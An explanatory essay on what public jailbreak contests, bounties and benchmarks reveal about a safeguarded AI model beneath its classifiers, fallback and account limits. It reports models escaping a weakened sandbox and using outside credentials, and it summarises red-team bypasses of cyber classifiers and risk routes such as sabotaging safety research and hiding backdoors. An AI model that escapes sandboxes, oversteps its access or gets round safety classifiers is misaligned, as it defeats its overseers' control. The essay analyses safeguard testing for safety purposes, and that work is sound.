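# What public testing of a safeguarded AI system shows about the model underneath

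## The layers around a deployed model, and who uses it without them

A large language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training until the program built on them produces useful text. AI companies rarely offer that program to the public by itself. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI use a larger system that adds standing instructions, filters, rules that send some questions to a different model, and limits on each account. These added layers make up the *safeguard stack*. The *underlying model* is the trained weights without these layers, including any refusals the company has trained into the weights.

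Much of what the public knows about how AI models misbehave comes from people who test the whole system. Some look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to produce what its safeguards should block. Some collect bounties for finding them, and many more describe what happened during ordinary work. Other people use the same model without some of the layers around it, or use a version that the company has retrained not to refuse.

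Anthropic's Claude models are an unusually clear example of this split. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The arrangement continued after a suspension that June and through two later updates. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, still describes the two as one underlying model.

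### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks Fable for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a known flaw in a web browser to take control of a visitor's computer. Security firms write such code to test their clients' defences, and criminals write it too. Anthropic classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and aims to block it on Fable until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate.

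Even if the request reached the weights alone, with no filter involved, the model might still decline it. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to act as an assistant. Part of that training, which Anthropic calls harmlessness training, teaches the model to decline some requests. This *trained refusal* is the only layer that sits in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies it too. The other layers run outside the weights, so the operator can remove them for one customer and keep them for another without changing the model.

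In practice, the operator places a *system prompt* before the user's request, with standing instructions about the model's role, its tone and the topics that need care. The model reads these instructions along with the user's words, so a system prompt steers the model but does not add a separate barrier. When Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and left the repair of the weights to future training. A tester on claude.ai gets the model with this fix, but a developer who connects through the programming interface (the API) writes a different system prompt, or none, and may see the uncorrected behaviour.

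The next layer is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor the traffic and block what they classify as harmful. Fable's cybersecurity classifier works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a language model trained for the purpose, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks it feared most and attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks that take the model many steps with tools.

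Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains to customers that the input checks cover memory, files and web search results as well as the user's latest message. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic also deliberately sets the boundary wide, accepting that the classifier will block some harmless requests, in a zone it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

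If the exploit request passes as innocent debugging, the reply may still reveal its purpose. Output classifiers scan the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit-writing tasks, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, and the underlying model was doing the work until then.

In Anthropic's apps, a block usually leads to *fallback*, in which the system sends the flagged request to a different and usually weaker model, tells the user, and labels the answer with that model's name. By the autumn of 2026, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, both of which have their own safeguards. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The API by default blocks the request and gives a reason, and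 developers who want fallback must set it up. Because of fallback, Anthropic treats Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and anyone who cites a Fable transcript as evidence needs to know which model wrote the passage.

For a couple of days in June 2026, one of Fable 5's original safeguards, aimed at people using the model to build rival frontier models, operated without notifying the user. According to OODA Loop, it limited the model's effectiveness through changes to the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the activations) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic replaced it with visible fallback by 11 June. Until then, a tester in that domain who got a weak answer could not have told whether the safeguard had caused it.

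The outermost layers apply to accounts. Rate limits cap how fast an account can send requests, which hampers attacks that depend on trying thousands of variations. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, though not for cybersecurity requests blocked this way. For Fable, Mythos and later models of similar capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It may warn, suspend or ban accounts that break the rules. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. Those figures cover every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't measure the number of jailbreaks.

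### What the layers guard against

The exploit request raises the questions of whether the underlying model can write the exploit (its *capability*) and how likely it is to do so in a given setting (its *propensity*). When Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on ExploitBench with safeguards off, the model achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome on the scale, in more than half of the 41 test environments. This result demonstrates capability, but it doesn't show how often the model would write an exploit for a stranger who asked, or whether it would ever use one unasked.

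Those last two possibilities are different propensities that people often confuse. *Misuse compliance* is helping a user who wants something harmful. *Own-initiative harm* is a harmful act that no user requested, typically a step toward finishing an ordinary task. Anthropic scores the two separately in its behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes another across many simulated scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts.

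*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test that gives some idea of the harm models do on their own initiative. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment walled off from other systems) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A model could do well on one propensity and badly on the other. For example, it might refuse every question about weapons but still use a password it found because that was the quickest way to complete the job.

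Most classifiers are meant to stop the model from helping with misuse, and only in a few domains. Fable's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a competing model on Claude's outputs, and a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development. The cybersecurity classifier doesn't cover fraud, cheating in games or cryptocurrency theft. Other classifiers catch some of these, and Anthropic does not regard all such topics as harmful. At launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. So in the great majority of sessions, the public gets answers from the same weights that Mythos users have.

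These filters mostly miss harm that a model causes on its own initiative, though a filter that looks for exploit code should catch an exploit whether or not the user asked for it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers in its August 2026 Risk Report. They include deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors hidden in code and tampering with the training data of later models. A classifier that looks for weapons questions would catch little of this. Anthropic's definition of misalignment even covers cases where the output looks benign.

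Filters against harm that a model initiates itself do exist in testing and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it in the summer of 2026 for its internal evaluations, and put a similar one into its higher-risk training environments.

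### Who uses the model with fewer layers

How much of the stack surrounds a model depends on who is using it. Four groups matter.

| Who | Which weights | Which outside layers |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The released model, with its trained refusals | The full stack |
| Trusted-access partners | The same weights as the public | Classifiers lifted in the partner's field; others may remain |
| Company staff and contracted testers | The released model, versions retrained not to refuse, or models the company never releases | Varies with the task; often no blocking classifiers |
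| Holders of open or stolen weights | A copy, which they can retrain | None, unless they add their own |

*Trusted access* programmes give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. The first partners to receive Mythos 5 belonged to Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations that defend important software. It had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries by the time Help Net Security published *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Since then, Anthropic has let organisations apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Under the plan Anthropic announced in June, biology researchers would get a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. A report of what "Mythos" did therefore needs to specify which safeguards were active in the version used.

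Company staff and contracted testers often work with a *helpful-only variant*, a version of the model trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. They use it because a refusal shows little about whether the model could help to make a weapon, for example. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert red-teaming in biology, and it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

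Access without the full safeguards extends beyond Anthropic's staff. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had that access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Staff also have access to unreleased models. The Risk Report describes one, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic does not plan to release. The public cannot test it through jailbreaks or bounties, so any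 inference about its behaviour has to come from related models.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and has no account that the developer could ban. Some developers publish *open weights*, which anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this. A stolen copy would still have its trained refusals, but whoever held it could try to remove them with further training.

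### Two meanings of "raw model"

People often call whatever lies behind the safeguards the "raw model", which can mean either of two things. One is the same weights with the outside layers removed, which is roughly what a Mythos user has. The other is different weights, retrained so that they no longer refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models blurs the two when it says the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and, a few lines later, that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards". Yet Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, as one would expect if removing the filters left its training intact.

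Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so when no filter fires and the system prompts are alike, Fable's answers come from the same model that Mythos users have. A helpful-only variant was trained differently, so public tests show less about it. Anthropic expected the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to be about as capable as the final model in areas relevant to risk, but did not compare the two directly. It is unclear whether such variants also resemble the public model in what they do unasked, since training that removes refusals might change other habits.

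How much can we learn from public jailbreaks, bounties and everyday use of the whole system about its less protected versions, meaning the same weights without their outside layers and the weights retrained not to refuse? Does the answer differ between helping with misuse and doing harm unasked?

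## How much a failed or successful attack can tell us about the model

Suppose a tester sends Fable a thousand differently worded requests for a working exploit and gets none. Perhaps the underlying model declined every time, or perhaps it would have written most of the exploits and the classifiers stopped it. To tell these cases apart we need two quantities. Let p be the share of attempts in which the underlying model would produce harmful output if nothing outside it intervened, counting its trained refusals as part of the model. Let t be the *pass-through rate*, the share of those harmful exchanges that the outside layers fail to stop. The tester then sees successes at the rate

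q = p × t

and sees nothing else. One success per thousand attempts fits a model that always complies, behind filters that stop 99.9% of its harmful answers. It fits equally well a model that complies once in a thousand times with no working filter at all, and every pair in between with the same product. Further attempts sharpen the estimate of q without separating p from t, so nobody can recover p from results at the interface unless they know t from somewhere else.

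Since t can't exceed 100%, p is at least as large as q. The success rate at the interface therefore gives a lower bound on the model's own rate, but no upper bound. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Jailbreak techniques keep developing and no tester finds them all, so tests with the safeguards on give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause.

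### When every attempt fails

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the rest, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn). This probability is about 5% when q is 3/n and lower when q is larger, so after n failures and no successes, 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on q. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same calculation to find how many queries a tester needs. For a behaviour that occurs on 0.1% of inputs, a 95% chance of catching it takes 2,996 queries, and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

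The bound on the model's own rate follows by dividing by t, which gives 3/(n × t). With 3,000 straight failures, q is below about 0.1%, but what that implies for p depends almost entirely on the filters:

| Pass-through rate t | 95% upper bound on p after 3,000 failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100%, which is no bound at all |

At a pass-through rate of 0.1%, a tester would need 150,000 failures to get the same 2% bound as in the first row, and few outsiders could run that many attempts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that when evaluators have access only to the commercial product, the guardrails can obscure what the model is able to do and the rate limits may also prevent statistically significant results.

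### A careful model and a compliant one

An upper bound is imprecise, and often it would be enough to know which of two kinds of model is behind the filters. Suppose a careful model would give harmful output in 1% of attempts and a compliant one in 86%, and both are behind filters with a pass-through rate of 0.1%. The table gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the result should shift anyone's odds between the two models.

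| Result | If careful | If compliant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filtered attempts, no success | 99.0% | 42.3% | 2.3 to 1 for careful |
| 1,000 filtered attempts, at least one success | 1.0% | 57.7% | 58 to 1 for compliant |
| 10 unfiltered attempts, no success | 90.4% | about 3 in a billion | 300 million to 1 for careful |

Someone who started at even odds would be only about 70% confident in the careful model after a thousand failed attacks with the filters on. If one or more of those attacks succeeded, they would be about 98% confident in the compliant model. Ten failed attacks with the filters off would make them almost certain that the model is the careful one.

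The asymmetry arises because t cancels out of the ratio for a successful attempt but not for a failed one. For a single success, the ratio is (86% × t) to (1% × t), which is 86 to 1 however tight the filters are. For a single failure, it is (1 − 1% × t) to (1 − 86% × t). Both terms approach 1 as t shrinks, so tighter filters make a failed attack less informative about the model. At a pass-through rate of 0.1%, each failure moves the odds by less than a tenth of a percent, and it takes about 2,300 filtered failures to match one unfiltered failure.

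A success is often very good evidence, but the ratio of 58 to 1 depends on knowing t. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that the filters pass 0.1% or 5% of harmful exchanges. A success could then come from a compliant model behind strict filters or from a careful model behind weak ones, and the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. The thousand failures are slightly stronger evidence than before, at 3.8 to 1, because they nearly rule out a compliant model behind weak filters. For a tester this unsure about t, one success and a thousand failures are therefore about equally strong evidence. A genuine success still proves that the model produced the output at least once, while no number of failures can prove that it never would.

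The success also has to be genuine. Large tests usually rely on another AI model to judge the answers, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. If a judge makes this mistake once in a thousand answers, the careful model in the example above would appear to fail at least once in 64% of thousand-attempt runs and the compliant one in 84%, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. When real successes are this rare, a person has to check each apparent success.

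### Real prompts and real attackers

The 3/n rule works only if attempts are independent, and attacks on AI systems rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 failures came from 30 jailbreak ideas, each tried in 100 wordings. If the wording doesn't affect whether an idea works, the tester has in effect run only 30 trials. The upper bound on the share of ideas that succeed is then about 10%, a hundred times looser than the 0.1% obtained by counting every attempt. Even with a pass-through rate of 5%, this puts no limit on p.

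Prompts also differ widely in how often they work, and p is only the average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that looked like failures had small but non-zero probabilities, so a request the model refused on most tries would sometimes yield useful instructions. Much of the risk in a large deployment came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Suppose one prompt in a thousand works 90% of the time and the rest never work. A tester who draws 100 prompts will miss it about nine times in ten and report no successful attacks, but anyone who finds it can use it repeatedly.

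Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, and they used this to forecast the risk in large deployments from small tests. They used 900 queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the risk at 90,000 queries, and were within a factor of ten about six times in seven. However, they mostly computed elicitation probabilities from the model's word-by-word probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not display. Their simulated attackers also did not learn from failed attempts.

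Real attackers learn from their failed attempts. A bounty hunter who notices that one phrase triggers a block will drop that phrase, so the hundredth attempt has a better chance than the first. A long failed campaign by skilled people is therefore better evidence than the same number of random failures, although much of what it supports is a low t, the share of attempts that get past the filters. When such a campaign succeeds, its overall success rate means little, because the attacker was changing the odds all along. The rate means even less if the attacker publishes the one success without the number of failures before it. Repeating the successful prompt is more useful. A universal jailbreak that reliably gets past the filters brings t close to 100% for everyone who uses it, so testers can observe the model almost directly until the company patches it.

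However, testers see the model's response to a disguised request, and the formula q = p × t is exact only if p and t describe the same set of attempts. Suppose half of a tester's requests are plain, and the model would comply with 90% of these, but the filters stop every one. The other half are disguised. The model complies with 10% of them, and the filters pass 10% of the resulting harmful answers. Over all attempts, the model's compliance rate p is 50%, and the attack success rate q is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. A tester who uses the 10% pass-through rate for disguised requests as t and divides q by it will conclude that p is 5%, a tenth of the true figure.

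Disguising a harmful request can make a model more or less likely to answer it. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised the unsafe response rate on average, but three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These systems may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, not because of the request inside it, although errors by the judge or genuine robustness could also explain the result. A disguise can also make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found, in tests on models from 2024, that some jailbreaks cut accuracy on maths problems by up to 92% while others barely reduced it. A poor jailbroken answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do better.

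For these reasons, a success with a strange prompt shows what someone can lead a model to do, which may be far from what it does by default. A security partner with the classifiers lifted doesn't need a four-page role-play and simply asks. The jailbreak doesn't show how often the model agrees to that plain request.

Finally, the success may come from the Opus model that answers flagged requests. Suppose Fable's own model is the careful one above, and this fallback model gives harmful output in 0.5% of the requests it receives. Only about one in 500 successes would then come from Fable's weights. A tester who ignored the fallback model and divided the observed 0.5% by a pass-through rate of 0.1% would get a p of 500%, an impossible value that would at least alert them to the error. With less extreme numbers, the same error would produce a plausible but wrong value.

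### What testers can learn without opening the box

Testers have what auditors call *black-box access* when they can send inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. With a safeguarded system, however, those results reflect the model and its filters combined. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) objects that such access obscures which subsystems a product contains and doesn't let an auditor study its input or output filters separately. In the notation used here, the auditor gets q and can't split it. The paper adds that testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they rely on their own intuition about which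 ones matter.

Sometimes the interface shows whether a safeguard or the model itself stopped an attack. A tester can use Fable's fallback notices, and the reasons the API gives for its blocks, to sort the failures. If 990 out of 1,000 failures were blocks and 10 were ordinary refusals, those 10 came from the model. They are almost as strong evidence about the model as failures in a test without filters. They are slightly weaker because the filters passed only requests that looked innocent enough, and the model might treat the blocked ones differently. The method also fails when a safeguard works silently, as Fable 5's safeguard against building rival models did for its first days.

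A better remedy is to let testers turn the filters off. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can estimate how much protection the filters give by disabling classifiers and by querying helpful-only models. They still class this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only outputs. Testers can therefore separate p from t without seeing the weights if they can control the layers, which a company can allow through an ordinary API. Running the same prompts with the classifiers on and off gives q and p directly, and dividing q by p gives t. If the tester switches to a helpful-only variant instead, the weights change too, so the comparison mixes the effect of the filters with the effect of the retraining.

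If a company published t, outsiders could in principle divide q by t themselves. Srivastava works out the general form of this correction for a detector that reads a model's internal state and flags some share of inputs. To recover the true share, one subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides the result by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With no false alarms, this amounts to dividing by the sensitivity, just as we would divide q by t. The correction works only for someone who knows the detector's error rates, and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. For the compliant model behind filters with a pass-through rate of exactly 0.1%, estimating p with a standard error of ten percentage points would take about 86,000 attempts, compared with 12 if the filters were off.

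Srivastava's main results concern a harder problem that remains even without filters. He considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in tests and common in real use. Suppose the triggers make up 0.01% of test inputs and 50% of deployment inputs, and the model always causes harm on them. After 1,000 random tests, any method of estimating the harm rate in deployment will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't solve the problem in the worst case, because he can scatter the triggers so that every query has the same small chance of hitting one. These theorems are about models designed to be as hard to test as possible, and a skilled tester could probably learn more from testing real models.

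Even so, harm that a model does on its own initiative probably resembles the trigger problem more than the filter problem. Misuse filters mostly miss such harm, so t is close to 100% and a failure to find such behaviour is evidence that p is low, but only in the situations that testers created. Three thousand everyday coding sessions without such behaviour would put the rate below 0.1% for that kind of work. They would not show what the same model does when given a week-long research task and wide permissions inside a company.

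### The case for testing the whole system

Many people who work on safety would object that all this effort goes into measuring the wrong thing, and that we should test the system because the public never uses the bare model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineering assesses a product in its context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather for which a company designs a self-driving car. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, has become too narrowly focused on finding flaws in models.

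Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that a phishing email is malicious only because of the web page it links to. The model never sees that page, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Their argument is also a reason to treat p with caution. A model's rate of harmful output depends on the set of requests and the setting, and people can reasonably disagree about which requests belong in the set.

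The most developed version of the system view is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a product keeps risk below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. Experts draw up a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards and adds time for the accounts that a real attacker would lose to bans. A quantitative model then converts this delay into risk. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would reach a certain chance of causing a disaster after some number of weeks. With the guarded assistant, the same novice needs those weeks plus the evasion time to reach the same chance, and some would-be attackers give up before then.

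The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a bad case where a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a fix within a month would come in time. They acknowledge that this is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

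This argument is strong because it needs no estimate of p. Clymer and colleagues count trained refusals among the safeguards and assume that the assistant underneath would answer every request, which in effect sets p to 100%. They then ask whether the amount that gets through is still tolerable. If it is, the public is safe from this kind of misuse however compliant the model is. System-level benchmarks have a similar advantage. Maple and colleagues test only through the prompt interface and assume nothing about what is behind it, so they can score a bare model and a heavily guarded product on the same scale. They expect guarded systems to resist better, and to do better still when the model inside is also resilient.

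This is probably the right approach for deciding whether to release a product to the public, but not for assessing the risk from people who can use the model without safeguards. The central claim in the safety case begins "if safeguards are kept in place". To support it, Clymer and colleagues judge that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That leaves out the developer's own staff and partners for whom the developer removes safeguards on purpose. Such a case would not cover the roughly 50,000 contractors who could use Claude without its biological-weapons classifiers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommends testing safeguards both together and one by one, also states that it does not cover security against model theft.

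Bowen and colleagues conclude that if a model has dangerous capabilities without its mitigations but refuses reliably with them, it may be safe to offer through an API with suitable restrictions. They add that the company should still not give anyone full access to the model's internals, and should invest in protecting the weights from theft. A test of the finished product can't distinguish this model from a harmless one that also refuses, because attacks fail on both. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

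When the company lifts its classifiers for a user, that user's success rate depends only on how often the model itself complies. Suppose members of the public succeed in one attempt out of 2,000 (0.05%), behind filters that pass 0.1% of harmful exchanges. A trusted-access user who made the same requests without the filters would succeed half the time (0.05% ÷ 0.1%).

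## Public jailbreaks, bounties and benchmarks

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its safeguarded systems, and other groups score such systems with standard sets of jailbreaks. These tests directly measure q, the success rate at the interface. How much they also show about the model depends on which system people attacked, what counted as a success, and whether anyone recorded the attempts that narrowly failed.

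The table compares five contests. Anthropic described the two oldest in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the third in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The Fable 5 system card describes the last two.

| Contest | Target | Effort | Reward | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bounty, results published February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours in two months | Up to $15,000 | One jailbreak that draws detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | None found |
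| Open challenge, 3–10 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers | 339 participants, over 300,000 exchanges, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 in total | Detailed answers to all eight questions, with a larger prize for using one universal jailbreak | Four winning teams, one universal jailbreak |
| Standing bounty, terms of March 2026 | Anthropic's most advanced model with its live classifiers | Open-ended | Up to $35,000 per jailbreak | A new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to biology questions | Participants may not disclose findings |
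| Public Fable bounty, to 5 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards much like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Paid, amounts not given | Getting the model to complete offensive cyber tasks | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private Fable bounty, June 2026 | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Paid, amounts not given; later by the hour | Getting the model to complete offensive cyber tasks | None found |

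### What a universal jailbreak measures

The two contests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested a model from 2024, and its classifiers were early predecessors of the ones that guard Fable. The contests are still worth studying because Anthropic published more about them than about most later tests, and because its standing bounty keeps the same central rule.

In the closed bounty, participants could use any technique on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Nobody won, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical as a product.

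In the open challenge, which covered only chemical weapons, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The entrants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and patch the weakness. The grader compared each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, so Anthropic already had unfiltered answers of the kind that participants spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filter.

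A contest that counts only universal jailbreaks tests the filter. If the classifiers in the closed bounty had blocked one of the ten questions perfectly and let everything through on the other nine, the result would still have been no universal jailbreak, even if the model had answered those nine dangerous questions for everyone who asked. The result would also have been the same if the model had refused all ten by itself. When Anthropic ran separate automated tests with the classifiers off, 86% of jailbreak prompts succeeded against a slightly later version of the model, so the model's own refusals probably contributed little to the bounty's result.

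A universal jailbreak is more informative because the model has to comply on every question. The winning entry in the open challenge showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would give detailed answers to all eight chemical-weapons questions under at least one disguise. It didn't show how often the model would answer them if asked directly.

Anthropic's rule makes sense because a person planning a serious attack needs help with many steps, and a universal jailbreak means they don't have to break the system again for each one. When deciding whether a product is safe to release, a universal jailbreak is probably the failure to worry about most.

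The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed that only universal jailbreaks counted as successes. He argued that a partial jailbreak, one that worked on some of the questions, would reveal worrying gaps in the protection. The open challenge partly supports his argument. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people got past the first question and only four got past the last. Under the universal rule, this counts as a single success, although hundreds of people had obtained an answer that the classifiers should have stopped.

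Those partial successes are the useful results for anyone studying the model, because in each one the model itself complied, but they vary a lot in seriousness. The first question asked about protective equipment for people who handle soman, a nerve agent. When Willison put it to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 answered readily and added a disclaimer. A simple count of partial successes would give an answer about gloves and masks the same weight as one about making the agent. It would be more useful to publish, for each question, how many attempts the classifiers blocked, how many the model refused and how many it answered.

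The standing bounty gives outsiders even less information. Participants sign an agreement not to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, including those Anthropic has already fixed. This keeps working attacks out of circulation, but the public can't count the failures or see the partial successes, so the lack of news from the programme is hardly evidence of anything.

### Attacks on Fable 5

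Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote a series of realistic offensive tasks for testers, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that weaker models, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so that if a tester could not get Fable to do one, the cause would be a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill. This sensible precaution would make many other jailbreak tests easier to interpret. But it doesn't show whether a trained refusal or an outside filter stopped the task, which is the distinction we would most like to make.

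Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran the bounty with Anthropic in two parts. The public part used Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable and a probe trained on the same data. Its 100,000 attempts are therefore evidence about Fable's filters, but not about how readily the underlying Fable model complies. The two jailbreaks that worked in the public part involved simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

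Only the private part used Fable, and all 2,000 submissions to it failed. If they were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.15%. But if the filters pass 0.15% of harmful exchanges or less, the success rate would be that low even if the model complied with every harmful request. Anthropic cautioned that participants had no API access, so they could not automate attacks on a large scale, and that they could not rewind a conversation after a block. It also said that the short duration and the checks on who could join kept the number of attempts on Fable low. A real attacker might face fewer of these obstacles.

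Skilled testers have defeated leading classifiers, and some of them made progress against Fable's within days. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row while using tools, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The Institute called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' strength, since much of the work went into adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

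Other testers had mixed results:

- Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable's, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It needed five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version. Another five days of work on a different method produced no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success.
- ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get any of the set tasks completed.
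- A partner that Anthropic did not name tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests. Fable complied with none of them.

The Institute's few days of work are probably better evidence about Fable's weights than the 2,000 failures in the private bounty. When a harmful request got past the classifiers, the trained refusals did not stop it either, at least on those prompts and assuming Fable, not the fallback model, wrote the answers. The other testers' failures fit a cautious model and a compliant one about equally well. The Institute's work does not give a success rate, however, because its staff were refining the attack as they went.

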